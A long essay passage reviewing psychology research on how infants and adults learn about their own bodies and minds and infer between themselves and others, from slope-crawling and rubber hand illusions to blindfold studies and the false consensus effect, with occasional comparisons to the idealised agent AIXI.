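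Toddlers sometimes make scale errors, such as trying to get into a toy car. When eight toddlers could choose between a large car and a tiny one, they always chose to drive the large one, which suggests that they have some idea of how big they are. *Understanding Why Children Commit Scale Errors* compares two explanations. A toddler may recognise the toy as a car, which triggers the plan of getting in before she can stop herself, or she may have a weak grasp of size. Ware and colleagues found in 2006 that children also try to put dolls into beds that are much too small for the dolls, so the error is not specific to the child's own body. Hagihara, Ishibashi and colleagues (2024), in *Large‐scale data decipher children's scale errors*, pooled data on 528 children from nine studies and noted that nobody yet has a unified explanation.

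Scale errors are therefore weaker evidence about self-placement than the trolley task. A child who gets stuck in a toy car probably has the information she needs and fails to use it in time. Adults also misjudge their own size. *Underestimation and Overestimation of Hand and Arm Length Coexist in Children* explains that they consistently underestimate the length of their hands, and one earlier study found that this error grows between the ages of six and ten. The researchers suggested that children's representations of their hands change more slowly than the hands grow.

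### What crawling teaches a walker

A baby learning to crawl has to find out what her body can do. To test whether babies know this, the psychologist Karen Adolph built a walkway with an adjustable slope. *Decisions at the Brink* describes a version that tilts from 0 to 50 degrees in two-degree steps. The researchers first find the steepest slope each infant can usually manage, so that they can judge "too steep" by that infant's ability. The infant's mother encourages her from the far end, and an experimenter stays beside her to catch her.

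In a study published in 1997, Adolph followed infants from their first weeks of crawling until they had been walking for some weeks. New crawlers went headfirst down slopes far beyond their ability. Over the following months their judgments became accurate, and they refused steep slopes or found another way down. When they began to walk, they went straight over the edge of slopes they had recently refused as crawlers. *The History and Philosophy of Ecological Psychology* summarises the result as no transfer at all from crawling to walking.

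The same infant could be cautious and reckless within minutes. New walkers tended to avoid going headfirst down a 36-degree slope when the experimenters started them at the top on their hands and knees, but they walked off it when the experimenters stood them up there.

Age doesn't explain this, because Kretch and Adolph (2013) found a difference between infants of the same age. They tested 12-month-olds at the edge of an adjustable drop. The 16 experienced crawlers refused to go over drops too high for them, but the 17 new walkers stepped over the edge again and again. Eighteen experienced walkers aged 18 months refused to walk over and climbed down in other ways. So months of crawling had not taught the new walkers to fear heights or to expect that falling would hurt them.

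When their posture stays the same, however, infants can adapt at once to a change in their bodies. In 2000, Adolph and Anthony Avolio dressed 14-month-olds in vests that held either feathers or a quarter of the child's body weight in lead. The load changed from one trial to the next, yet the children treated the same slopes as more dangerous when they were carrying the lead, so they hadn't simply memorised which slopes were safe.

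Like the caution of the agent whose trainer punishes it near a cliff, the experienced crawler's caution does not carry over to a new way of reaching the edge. The walker in the lead vest does better because she takes account of a change in her own body, but only as it affects a skill she has practised. An adult who refuses a stranger's pill needs to know that she can be injured or killed, but neither child does.

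### The rubber hand

Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen reported the rubber hand illusion in 1998. A participant rests her left arm on a table behind a screen that hides it, and keeps her eyes on a life-sized rubber left hand in front of her. The experimenter strokes the rubber hand and the hidden hand with two small brushes, matching the timing and place of the strokes as closely as possible. Many participants soon say that they seem to feel the touch where they see the brush, and that the rubber hand feels like their own.

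In a second experiment, Botvinick and Cohen asked participants to close their eyes and run their right index finger along the underside of the table until it was level with their left index finger. After the illusion, participants stopped too close to the rubber hand. Those who said the illusion had lasted longer made larger errors. When the experimenters stroked the real and rubber hands out of time, the illusion was much weaker.

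According to the usual explanation, the brain infers which things are part of its body from sight, touch and position sense (the sense of where one's limbs are without looking). Normally the three are consistent. In the rubber hand illusion, a person sees each stroke at the same moment they feel it, but sees the hand in a different place from where position sense locates it. The brain resolves most of this conflict by treating the rubber hand as the source of the feeling.

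A Bayesian version makes this more exact. Suppose the odds that the rubber hand is the participant's own start at 1 to 1,000. Suppose also that each matching stroke is twice as probable if the seen and felt strokes have a single cause as it is if they match by coincidence. After n matching strokes the odds are

$$\frac{1}{1000}\times 2^{n}$$

so ten strokes are enough to make them about even. Strokes that don't match lower the odds instead. These numbers are invented, but they show why the illusion takes a little time to begin and why timing matters.

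If the brain does treat the two hands as one, it still has to decide where the hand is. It can average the seen position $x_s$ and the felt position $x_f$, giving more weight to the sense with less random error:

$$\hat{x}=\frac{x_s/\sigma_s^2+x_f/\sigma_f^2}{1/\sigma_s^2+1/\sigma_f^2}$$

Here $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_f$ are the typical errors of sight and position sense. Suppose the rubber hand is 15 centimetres from the real one, sight is accurate to 1 centimetre and position sense to 3. Sight then gets nine times the weight of position sense, so the real hand should seem to be 13.5 centimetres closer to the rubber one than it is. But participants usually misplace their hands by only a few centimetres. One reason may be that the brain remains unsure whether sight and position sense are locating one hand or two. Another may be that the feeling of owning a hand depends on partly different processes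 from the sense of where it is, as *Children's responses to the Rubber Hand Illusion reveal dissociable pathways* suggests.

*Demand characteristics challenge effects in embodiment and presence* notes that the fake hand must have a suitable shape and orientation, which fits the idea that the brain starts with expectations about hands. But people can also accept surprising changes. In one virtual reality study, they still felt ownership after the experimenters had switched their left and right hands.

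Participants in the rubber hand illusion know throughout that the hand is rubber. Their self-models can therefore change while their beliefs about their bodies stay the same, so illusions of this kind are not evidence that people think their minds have moved.

### Seeing oneself from behind

In 2007, two groups of researchers extended the method to the whole body. Henrik Ehrsson gave seated participants a headset that showed the view from a pair of cameras two metres behind them, so that they saw their own backs. He prodded each participant's chest with a rod, out of sight, while moving a second rod towards a spot just below the cameras, where the chest would have been if the participant's eyes had been at the cameras. Participants saw a rod approach and felt a prod at the same moment, and they reported that they seemed to be sitting behind their own bodies. When Ehrsson swung a hammer at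 the empty spot below the cameras, they sweated more if the two rods had moved in time with each other than if they had not.

Bigna Lenggenhager and her colleagues, who included Metzinger, also showed people their own backs through a headset, but the participants were standing, and the experimenters stroked their backs. A participant saw the strokes land on a figure two metres in front of her while she felt them on her own back. The researchers then blindfolded her, moved her backwards and asked her to return to where she had been standing. When the strokes they saw and felt had matched, participants went too far, towards where they had seen the figure. Replacing the participant's image with a mannequin had a similar effect, but replacing it with a plain block did not.

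Ehrsson's participants felt that they were behind the body they saw, while Lenggenhager's felt drawn towards it. In both experiments, where people felt they were depended on where touch and sight coincided. We would expect this if the feeling of being somewhere behind the eyes is an estimate the brain makes from evidence.

Metzinger thinks out-of-body experiences gave people the idea of the soul. A later experiment came close to testing whether such experiences change how people feel about death. Pierre Bourdin and colleagues (2017) used virtual reality to give 32 women a virtual body, then raised their viewpoint out of it. Half continued to feel touches that matched what happened to the body below. The others, who no longer felt these touches, reported less fear of death afterwards. The researchers suggested that the experience made survival without a body seem more possible. But they measured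 fear rather than beliefs about minds, and participants could easily have guessed the experiment's purpose from seeing themselves float out of a body.

### Suggestion and expectation

Expectations may also affect reports of the rubber hand illusion, since anyone who watches an experimenter match two brushes can guess that something is supposed to happen. Lush and colleagues (2020), in *Trait phenomenological control predicts experience of mirror synaesthesia*, measured how readily people respond to hypnotic suggestion, for example by feeling an arm grow heavy when told it is. In their sample of 353 people, those who responded more to suggestion also reported stronger rubber hand illusions. The researchers proposed that some participants unknowingly produce the experience themselves to meet the expectations of the task. They suspected that full-body illusions have the same problem.

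Ehrsson, Fotopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *No specific relationship between hypnotic suggestibility and the rubber hand illusion*, replied that the same data do not show a specific link. Slater and Ehrsson (2022), in *Multisensory Integration Dominates Hypnotisability and Expectations in the Rubber Hand Illusion*, reanalysed the data in more detail. People at every level of suggestibility reported a stronger illusion when the strokes matched than when they did not, and the difference was no larger in more suggestible people. Suggestible people therefore seem to agree more with statements about strange experiences, whichever way the experimenter strokes the hand.

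This reply works only if unmatched strokes are a fair comparison. *Hypothesis awareness confounds asynchronous control conditions in indirect measures* argues that they are not, because participants can guess that the matched strokes are meant to produce the effect. The problem also affects indirect measures, such as where people think their hand is. In *Reply to*, an answer to Ehrsson and colleagues, Lush and Seth (2022) maintain that top-down control at least partly drives what people report.

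Both sides have argued from the same 353 people's answers, and analysing them further is unlikely to settle the matter. A better test would change something whose effect participants can't easily guess. Marie Chancel, Ehrsson and Wei Ji Ma ran such a test in 2022, adding visual noise to what participants saw while varying the delay between seen and felt strokes. If the brain weighs evidence, it should be less sure of the timing when the picture is noisy, and so tolerate longer delays. Participants were more likely to feel that the rubber hand was theirs when there was more noise. Few people would expect a worse view of the hand to make it feel more like their own, so this result is hard to explain by expectation.

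Suggestion probably strengthens what people report, but matching sight and touch also has its own effect. If Lush and colleagues were right about most of the effect, adults' sense of their bodies could still change, but in response to what they expect as well as what they see and feel. The evidence from infants would not change, since nobody thinks new walkers step off ledges because an experimenter expects them to.

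### Drink, sleep and blows to the head

People therefore learn what their bodies are like, and their representation keeps changing. The AIXI-like woman could do nearly all of this too. None of these tasks requires a participant to think that her own reasoning might change, so evidence on whether people think this has to come from elsewhere.

Alcohol is the most familiar case, and the best evidence comes from choices that need no physical coordination. In a field experiment published in 2019, the economist Frank Schilbach offered cycle-rickshaw drivers in Chennai, India, payments that depended on their being sober during the day. About half preferred these to unconditional payments, even when the choice could cost them money. Unlike AIXI, these drivers did not plan as if they would choose well later. Some may only have wanted help resisting temptation, as people also do with cigarettes or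 cake. But someone who refuses to sign a contract after four glasses of wine expects the wine itself to affect her judgment.

People also take it for granted that a blow to the head can affect memory. When Thomas Guilmette and Michael Paglia surveyed Americans in 2004, about four in ten agreed that a second blow to the head can help someone remember what the first made them forget. This is false and dangerous, but anyone who believes it must think that physical force can alter the mind. But the question was about injured people in general, so the AIXI-like woman could have given the same answer.

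Athletes often fail to apply this knowledge to themselves. In a study of American high school football players that Michael McCrea and colleagues published in 2004, fewer than half of those who had probably had a concussion during the season reported it. Most of those who didn't report it said they hadn't thought it was serious enough, and many didn't want to leave the game. Underestimating or hiding an injury is different from being unable to conceive that a tackle could impair one's thinking.

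People who are short of sleep can be poor judges of the state of their own minds. Hans Van Dongen and colleagues (2003) restricted some volunteers to six hours in bed a night for two weeks. Their attention and memory kept getting worse, but after the first few days they reported feeling only slightly sleepier. Although they knew, as nearly everyone does, that lack of sleep impairs thinking, they didn't notice how much it was impairing theirs.

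People who know that one thing impairs them may not apply that knowledge to another, much as infants may not apply what they learned from crawling when they start to walk. Drew Dawson and Kathryn Reid found in 1997 that after 17 hours awake, people did as badly on a tracking task as they did with a blood alcohol level of 0.05 percent, the legal limit for drivers in many countries. Yet many people who would never drive with that much alcohol in their blood do drive after being awake for 17 hours.

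Learning about one's own judgment differs from learning about slopes largely in the feedback. A baby who misjudges a slope finds out within a second. A tired or drunk adult has to assess her judgment by using it, so the tiredness or drink that causes an error also keeps her from noticing it. She usually learns about it from somebody else, from a record of what she did, or from a measurement. Hospitals tell patients not to sign legal documents for a day after sedation, and a patient can follow this advice even though she feels clear-headed.

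A woman who feels sober may blow into a breathalyser, see a reading of 0.09 percent and decide to wait until morning to send an angry email. She treats the reading as a reason to distrust her own thinking, which AIXI could not do.

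## How infants use their own experience to understand others

A breathalyser reading is useful to a woman who feels sober only because researchers have measured how alcohol affects other people. To apply their results to herself, she has to assume that she is like the people they tested. Psychologists have looked for the beginnings of this assumption in infants, mostly by studying the reverse inference, from oneself to others. They give a baby a new experience, such as wearing a blindfold, and see whether this changes what the baby expects of other people.

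### Analogy, simulation and theory

According to the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff's "like me" account, a baby's brain represents the movements she sees and the movements she makes in the same format from birth, as *The Peer Model Advantage in Infants’ Imitation of Familiar Gestures* explains. This lets her recognise an adult's action as one of her own. Over the following months she learns which feelings go with her actions, such as wanting a toy when she strains towards it. When she sees a man strain towards a toy, she infers that he wants it. Her inference is close to Mill's argument from analogy.

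*Neonatal Imitation* separates two steps in this account. The baby recognises that the man is like her, then infers that he has the kinds of mental states she has. The paper contrasts this with a view on which she takes neither step, and learning to reach just makes other people's reaches look purposeful to her. She would then benefit from being similar to other people without ever thinking of herself as similar to them, which would not be enough to answer yes to the likeness question.

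Philosophers including Robert Gordon and Alvin Goldman proposed in the 1980s that people understand each other by simulation. A man who wonders whether his sister will take an umbrella imagines looking out of her window at a dark sky, finds that he would take one, and expects her to do the same. He uses his own decision-making as a model of hers, so he needs no theory of how people make decisions.

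Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016) instead argue that infants have a general system for reasoning about agents. Among other principles, infants expect agents to act efficiently and consistently with their mental states. They apply these principles to anything they identify as an agent, so on this account their own experience has no special role.

These accounts predict different orders of development. If Meltzoff is right, newborns should be able to match what they see to what they do, and babies should understand an action in others only after they have performed it or something like it. Simulation theory also starts from one's own case, but it doesn't require this matching ability at birth. It predicts that children will mistakenly attribute their own wants and knowledge to people who don't share them. If babies have a general theory of agents, they should understand some actions they have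 never performed, and should not find their own minds much easier to understand than other people's.

### Do newborns imitate?

In 1977, Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that babies two to three weeks old copied adults who stuck out their tongues, opened their mouths or pushed out their lips. A baby that young has never seen her own face, so she can't have learned by looking that an adult's tongue corresponds to the one she feels in her own mouth. *Faces and Voices Processing in Human and Primate Brains* calls this the correspondence problem, and says the early results popularised the idea of an inborn module for imitation.

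Babies stick out their tongues anyway, so to show imitation, researchers have to show that babies do it more after seeing a tongue than after seeing something else. Elizabeth Ray and Cecilia Heyes reviewed 37 experiments covering 17 gestures and, according to *Enactivism and neonatal imitation*, found reliable evidence of copying only for sticking out the tongue. Even that might not be imitation, because the psychologist Susan Jones found that young babies also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and when they hear music. If babies do this when they are excited, and a tongue excites them more than the comparison gesture does, they will seem to copy it.

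In 2016, Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues published a much larger study, which tested 106 babies at one, three, six and nine weeks of age. The researchers showed them nine gestures or sounds made by a person and two movements made by objects. The babies were just as likely to produce each gesture after seeing something else as after seeing that gesture. The researchers could reproduce earlier findings of imitation by using only some of their comparisons, which suggests that those findings depended on which comparisons each study made.

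Meltzoff and colleagues replied in 2018 that the study had eleven flaws, all of which made imitation harder to detect. They reanalysed its data and found that babies did copy the tongue gesture at all four ages. But this is the only gesture that excitement could explain, so the reanalysis adds little support for the broader claim. *Positive evidence for neonatal imitation* (Nagy, Pilling and colleagues, 2019) gives more direct support. It reports that 42 babies no more than three days old copied a head tilt and gestures with two and three fingers, as well as a tongue gesture.

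A 2021 meta-analysis by Jacqueline Davis and colleagues combined 336 results from 26 articles. On average, babies seemed to imitate, with a fairly large effect of 0.68 standard deviations, but the results varied greatly between studies. None of 13 differences in method explained the variation, but the researchers' affiliations did. Some laboratories may have a skill for eliciting imitation that nobody has described, or they may have collected and analysed data in ways that favoured a positive result. *Neonatal Imitation, Intersubjectivity, and Children With Atypical Development* adds that researchers may have left negative results unpublished, which would inflate the average.

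The evidence is too weak to support a theory of social understanding, but the "like me" account could still be correct without it. Parents imitate their babies constantly, and *Imitation recognition and its prosocial effects in 6-month old infants* describes theories that this imitation teaches babies what their own actions look like. A baby who smiles and sees a parent smile back can learn to link making a smile with seeing one.

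*Predictive learning* describes a robot that learned to link its own actions with another person's. While interacting with a carer, it associated its motor commands with what it saw. Its vision was poor at first, like a baby's, so it couldn't distinguish its own hand movements from the carer's and linked its commands to both. These links remained after its vision improved. So a learner can learn to match its own actions with others' without being able to do so from the start, though this doesn't show that babies learn it in the same way.

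### Sticky mittens

Whether or not newborns imitate, older babies might use their own actions to understand other people's. The usual test comes from a 1998 study by the psychologist Amanda Woodward. A baby watches a person repeatedly reach for a bear on the left rather than a ball on the right. The toys then swap places. Six- and nine-month-olds looked longer when the person reached for the ball in the bear's old place than when she reached for the bear in its new place. They seem to have expected her to still want the bear.

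In Woodward's test, three-month-olds, who can't yet reach for and grasp things, look equally long whether the person reaches for the same toy as before or the other one. Jessica Sommerville, Woodward and Amy Needham (2005) gave babies of this age mittens covered in Velcro, and a bear and a ball that stuck to them. For 200 seconds the babies could pick up the toys by batting at them. Half did this before the test and half afterwards. Only those who had used the mittens first looked longer when the person reached for the other toy.

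Sarah Gerson and Woodward repeated the result in 2014 and added babies who only watched someone else move the toys. Watching did not have the same effect, so the baby's own action seems to matter. Marta Bakker and colleagues found that after training, four-month-olds' brains responded more strongly to a picture of a hand reaching towards an object than to one of a hand reaching away. This response normally appears at about six months.

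van den Berg and Gredebäck (2020), in *The sticky mittens paradigm*, reviewed this research and called the effects on how babies see other people's actions clear and robust. They counted six independent studies that found such effects, but one of the six did not train babies at all. The effect is also narrow. As Liu (2019) points out, trained babies attribute a goal to another person only if she wears the same mittens and touches the same toys. A baby who had learned from her own case what reaching is for should understand a bare hand reaching for a cup.

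It's also unclear whether the mittens teach babies to reach. Of the five studies with independent data that van den Berg and Gredebäck examined, two found an immediate improvement, one found a delayed improvement and two found none. *Assessing the Impact of Movement Consequences on the Development of Early Reaching* describes a comparison of sticky and non-sticky mittens. After two weeks, only babies with the non-sticky mittens reached significantly more than babies with no training. If sticky mittens don't make babies better at reaching, improved skill can't explain why those babies see other people's reaches differently.

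The mittens may instead teach babies that touching an object changes it, since the toy moves with the baby's hand, as Woo, Liu and Spelke (2023) suggest in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*. In experiments by Liu and others, untrained three-month-olds watched a person reach over a barrier to a ball that lit up when she touched it. Once the barrier was gone, they expected her to reach straight for the ball. They did not expect this if her hand had stopped short of the ball and the ball had lit up by itself. These babies had never reached over anything, but they expected an efficient action when they could see what it achieved.

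### What a reach is for

Woo and colleagues then asked why untrained babies fail Woodward's test. A person who always reaches for the bear on the left may want the bear, or may want to touch that spot. They showed three-month-olds reaches that separated these possibilities. The table gives the average number of seconds babies looked at each kind of reach afterwards.

| What the baby had seen | Babies | Reach for a new object | Reach to a new place |
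|---|---|---|---|
| Same object, same place | 20 | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| Same object, two places | 24 | 13.2 | 9.5 |
| Two objects, same place | 24 | 7.3 | 13.2 |
| Two objects, same place, new arm movement at test | 24 | 9.3 | 15.0 |

Babies who had seen someone keep reaching for the same object as it moved were more surprised when the person reached for a different object. Those who had seen someone keep reaching to the same place were more surprised when the person reached somewhere else. In a final experiment, the actor's hand just fell on the object, and the babies did not form such expectations.

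A simple calculation shows how babies could learn this way. Suppose a baby starts out thinking that a reach is as likely to be for a place as for an object. If the bear never moves, both ideas predict every reach equally well, so the odds stay even however many reaches she sees. If the bear does move, someone who doesn't care about it will still reach to its location about half the time. Each reach that follows the bear then doubles the odds that the person wants it, and six such reaches make them 64 to 1. An older baby who starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of objects will expect the person to want the bear even if it has never moved. The numbers are invented, but experience of reaching could change what babies expect people to want in this way, without giving them the idea of wanting itself.

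Woo and colleagues object to the view that babies learn about goals from their own actions. They argue that a baby who felt only her arm moving and saw only a toy getting nearer would need some notion of a goal before she could think of her own reach as having one, so the idea may have to come from somewhere else. They also point out that babies understand agents that jump over barriers or climb hills long before they can do either. *Goal representation in the infant brain* adds that babies attribute goals to non-human agents whose movements they could not match to their own.

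The general theory therefore explains more of what young babies understand than the "like me" account does. But the samples are small, and Woo and colleagues ran the first experiment in a laboratory and the others by video call because of the pandemic. The mittens may also have done more than draw attention to the toys, because babies who watched someone else move the toys had the same chance to learn that touching a toy moves it but didn't learn as much.

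### What a blindfold does

A blindfold allows a cleaner test, because wearing one shows infants that it blocks sight, which is hard to learn by looking at it. Twelve-month-olds usually look where an adult turns her head, even if a cloth covers her eyes. They are less likely to do so if her eyes are closed, so they seem to understand eyelids before blindfolds.

Meltzoff and Rechele Brooks (2008) let some 12-month-olds wear an opaque blindfold. *A Bayesian Developmental Approach to Robotic Goal-Based Imitation Learning* describes two comparison groups, one that wore a cloth with a window in it and one that had no such experience. An adult then put on the opaque blindfold and turned her head towards an object. Infants who had worn an opaque blindfold followed her turn less often than infants in the other two groups.

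Meltzoff and Brooks ruled out the possibility that these infants had only learned that nothing interesting happens when a blindfold is around. They gave 18-month-olds a trick blindfold that looked opaque but that the wearer could see through. Infants this age normally don't follow the head turns of a blindfolded adult, but those who had worn the trick blindfold followed them more often than those who had worn an opaque one or none. The two blindfolds looked the same from outside, so the infants could only have learned the difference by wearing them.

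The blindfold tests are the best evidence that infants infer from themselves to others. Unlike the mittens, the blindfold gave the infants no new skill and didn't change how the adult's movements looked. The AIXI-like woman doesn't start out treating her own experience as a guide to other people's. She would learn from wearing the blindfold that it darkened her own view, but she would still have to watch other people to learn what it did to theirs. However, a blindfold affects what reaches the mind rather than how the mind works. An infant could pass these tests if she thought other people had eyes like hers, whatever she thought about their reasoning.

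Atsushi Senju, Victoria Southgate and colleagues (2011) extended the method to beliefs. Eighteen-month-olds wore either an opaque blindfold or a trick one that they could see through. They then watched an actor see an object in a box. While she wore a blindfold that looked like theirs, a puppet took the object away. An eye tracker recorded where the infants looked just before she reached. Those who had worn the opaque blindfold expected her to reach for the box where she had last seen the object. Those who had worn the trick one did not, presumably because they thought she had seen the puppet take the object.

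If this result is right, 18-month-olds can use their own experience to work out what someone else can see and, from that, what she falsely believes. But the result comes from a small study, and the way it measured infants' expectations has since come into doubt.

### ManyBabies 2

Several influential studies from 2007 onwards used anticipatory looking, which means inferring what an infant expects from where she looks before an event. The studies seemed to show that children understand false beliefs well before the age of four, when they begin to answer questions about them correctly. Many attempts to repeat the results have failed. *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (Zimmer, 2025) includes a report on ManyBabies 2, a project in which supporters and critics of the early claims designed a new test together. According to the report, two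 laboratories worked with some of the original researchers on one of the failed attempts.

The new test required less than an understanding of false belief. Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, tested whether people distinguish someone who knows where a thing is from someone who doesn't. In their cartoon, one character chases another, which runs through a tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y and hides in a box at one of the two exits. The chaser follows it through the tunnel. After four such scenes, the hider moves from one box to the other. In one version the chaser sees this, and in the other it is away and returns afterwards. The chaser then enters the tunnel, the picture freezes for four seconds, and an eye tracker records which exit the viewer watches.

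Someone who keeps track of what the chaser knows should look at the hider's exit more when the chaser saw the move than when the chaser did not. The 703 adults did this, but the 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months and tested in 37 laboratories, did not clearly distinguish between the two versions.

The toddlers probably did understand that the chaser wanted to find the hider, because in the last of the four opening scenes they looked towards the correct exit more often than chance would predict. But they looked at it less often with each scene, while adults looked at it more often, so the toddlers may have been losing interest before the test began. The researchers had also warned in advance that a negative result could not show that toddlers ignore what others know, because the hider's two moves made the story more complicated than such a test requires.

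The result still weakens the case for early belief attribution, because a child who can work out that someone has a false belief should also be able to tell whether that person knows something. The sample was also far larger than in any earlier study of this kind. Researchers can no longer assume that a toddler's anticipatory looks show what she thinks others believe. Other methods may work better. In another of Zimmer's studies, 27-month-olds heard different speakers say that they "know" or "think" something and preferred to rely on the one who said "know", which suggests that they have some grasp of the difference between knowing and thinking.

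Senju's result is therefore doubtful until someone repeats it with a larger sample. The difficulty doesn't affect Meltzoff and Brooks's experiments, which measured whether infants followed an adult's head turn after it happened. Wearing a blindfold probably teaches infants what other people can see, but it is much less certain that they also infer what other people believe.

### Broccoli and crackers

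It is a mistake to use oneself as a guide to people who are different. In 1997, Betty Repacholi and Alison Gopnik tested whether toddlers know this. They offered toddlers raw broccoli and crackers, and nearly all preferred the crackers. An experimenter then tasted both foods. With some toddlers she acted delighted by the crackers and disgusted by the broccoli, and with others she did the reverse. She then held out her hand between the two bowls and asked the toddler for some food.

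The 14-month-olds who gave the experimenter something mostly gave her crackers, whichever food she had liked. The 18-month-olds mostly gave her broccoli if she had liked broccoli. They also handed over crackers when she had liked those, so they weren't just keeping the crackers for themselves.

Simulation predicts the younger toddlers' mistake, since a toddler who asks herself which food she would want will choose crackers. But they might also have misunderstood the experimenter's expression, or given her the food they thought was nice. The older toddlers' success is easier to interpret. They treated the experimenter as someone who, like them, has likes and dislikes, but different ones. A full yes to the likeness question requires recognising both the similarity and the difference, because a person who expected everyone to share all her tastes would be wrong about most people.

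Toddlers find some differences between their own view and another person's harder to understand than others. In *Do toddlers reason about other people's experiences of objects?*, Woo, Chisholm and Spelke (2024) tested whether toddlers consider how a picture looks to someone on the other side of it. A face that looks upside down to the toddler, for example, might look upright to that person. The toddlers considered whether an actor could see a picture, but not how it looked to him. An opaque blindfold blocks the view entirely, which may be one reason infants can learn how it affects what other people see.

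### From other people back to oneself

The woman who put down the stranger's pill reasoned in the other direction, from someone else to herself. Hyowon Gweon and Laura Schulz (2011) found something similar in 16-month-olds. The infants watched two adults try to make a toy play music. In one version, each adult succeeded once and failed once, which suggests a faulty toy. In the other, one adult always succeeded and the other always failed, which suggests that some people can't work it. When the infants then tried the toy, it didn't play.

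Infants who had reason to blame the toy tended to reach for a different one. Infants who had seen one adult fail every time were more likely to hand the toy to a parent, as if they thought they too might be doing it wrong. They had apparently used what happened to other people to decide whether the problem was in themselves. Their conclusion was about what they could do rather than how they think. An agent like AIXI might manage this as well, since it could learn that its arm is bad at pressing buttons.

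A well-known test with older children examines their thinking more directly. In 1988, Gopnik and Janet Astington showed children a Smarties box that turned out to contain pencils. They asked the children what another child would think was in the box, and what they themselves had thought before it was opened. Many three-year-olds answered "pencils" to both questions, although they had said "Smarties" a few minutes earlier. Most five-year-olds got both right. They understood that they had been wrong about the box and that another child would make the same mistake.

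In 2001, Henry Wellman and colleagues combined 178 studies of false belief and found that, at every age, children did about as well on questions about their own beliefs as on questions about other people's. This favours the view that children apply one developing theory to everybody, including themselves. If they learned about belief from their own case, questions about themselves should have been easier. A supporter of simulation can reply that to remember what she used to think, a child has to imagine being someone who hasn't seen the pencils, just as she does for another child. But that would mean she has no more direct access to her own past beliefs than to another child's present ones, and has to work out both in the same way.

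## How adults infer between themselves and others

Unlike the children who saw the Smarties box, adults can give numerical estimates about other people, so researchers can compare how much weight adults give their own case with how much they should give it. Most of this research is about social projection, the use of one's own attitudes, choices or experiences to estimate those of other people. Less of it covers the inference from others to oneself, which Bensinger says AIXI cannot make about its own mind.

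### The sandwich board

In a study reported in *The “False Consensus Effect”* (Ross, Greene and House, 1977), an experimenter asked 80 Stanford students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". They could refuse and still get course credit. Each student then estimated what percentage of others would agree. The average estimate was 62.2 percent among the 48 who had agreed and 33.0 percent among the 32 who had refused.

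The same thing happened when another 320 students read four stories and imagined making the choice. The two sides' estimates differed by an average of 17 percentage points. The effect also appeared for habits and tastes, though less reliably. Students who preferred brown bread thought that 52.5 percent of students did, while those who preferred white bread put the figure for brown at 37.4 percent. The difference went in the expected direction for 32 of the 34 traits in this study, but about half of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

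*False Consensus Effect*, a textbook chapter by Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, defines the effect as overestimating how many people share one's beliefs and behaviour. The experiments used a slightly different measure, the gap between the estimates of people who made different choices. In one experiment, 60 percent of the students agreed to wear a sandwich board, so those who agreed were nearly right about how many others would, while those who refused were far off. Ross and colleagues point out that a man who would walk a tightrope between skyscrapers knows that few others would, but thinks it less peculiar than other people do.

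The students also judged the personalities of people who agreed or refused to wear the board. Students who had refused inferred more about someone who agreed than about someone who refused. Those who had agreed inferred about as much from either choice.

Some of the false consensus effect may arise because people interpret the question differently. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990) found that the effect was larger for items that left more room for interpretation. A woman who prefers city life may be thinking of theatres, while her brother, who prefers the country, is thinking of traffic. Each could be right about how many people would share their preference if those people pictured city life the same way.

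### A sample of one

The two groups of students can't both have been right, but both may have reasoned well. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1989 that they had different evidence, because each student knew only their own choice for certain. In *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, Krueger and Clement (1994) explain the argument with an urn of coloured chips. A woman who has drawn a blue chip should think blue chips are more common than her fiancé does if he hasn't drawn any. Similarly, if she likes Bergman's films and he doesn't, their own tastes give them conflicting evidence about how popular the films are.

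Suppose someone has no idea what share $x$ of people would choose A rather than B, and treats every share from 0 to 1 as equally probable. This is called a uniform prior. If she is a typical member of the group, the probability that she herself chooses A is $x$, so choosing A makes the larger shares more probable in proportion to their size. The probability that the next person also chooses A is then

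$$\frac{\int_0^1 x\cdot x\,dx}{\int_0^1 x\,dx}=\frac{1/3}{1/2}=\frac{2}{3}$$

Someone who chose B should estimate that 1/3 of people would choose A. More generally, after seeing $k$ out of $n$ people choose A, the estimate is $(k+1)/(n+2)$, which is the observed proportion after adding one imaginary person who chose A and one who chose B.

The gap between 2/3 and 1/3 is 33 points, slightly more than the 29 points between the two groups at Stanford, so those students would not have projected too much if they had known only their own choices. But they knew a good deal about other students, which should have reduced the gap. Suppose two people have each watched ten others choose, and four of the ten chose A. The person who chose A has seen five of eleven people choose A, counting herself, so she should estimate 6/13, or 46 percent. The person who chose B has seen four of eleven and should estimate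 5/13, or 38 percent. The gap is now 8 points because each person's own choice is only one case among eleven.

Dawes's argument partly answers the complaint that Mill generalises from a single case. The first case is the most informative, moving the estimate from 1/2 to 2/3, whereas a second case of the same kind moves it only to 3/4. However, the calculation works only for someone who already counts herself as a member of the group, so it can't show that she is one.

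AIXI would not make this inference. Its actions are only inputs to its programs, so choosing A doesn't make any program more or less probable. If the AIXI-like woman began with the same uniform prior and watched the same ten people, she would estimate 5/12 whichever option she had chosen.

### More than one case deserves

People who reasoned as Dawes recommends would give a stranger's answer as much weight as their own. Krueger and Clement tested this with 97 students, who first said whether they agreed that "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly." A computer then appeared to pick an earlier participant at random and showed that person's answer, and the students estimated what percentage of people would agree. The table compares their estimates with those that follow from a uniform prior.

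| Who agreed with the statement | Estimate from a uniform prior | Students' average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Both people | 75 | 71 |
| Only the student | 50 | 59 |
| Only the other person | 50 | 47 |
| Neither | 25 | 40 |

On average, a student's own answer moved the estimate by 21.2 points and the other person's by 9.5. The students also expected the other person to project. They guessed that someone who agreed would estimate 66 percent and someone who disagreed 48 percent, a gap close to the one between their own estimates. They apparently didn't allow for the same tendency in themselves.

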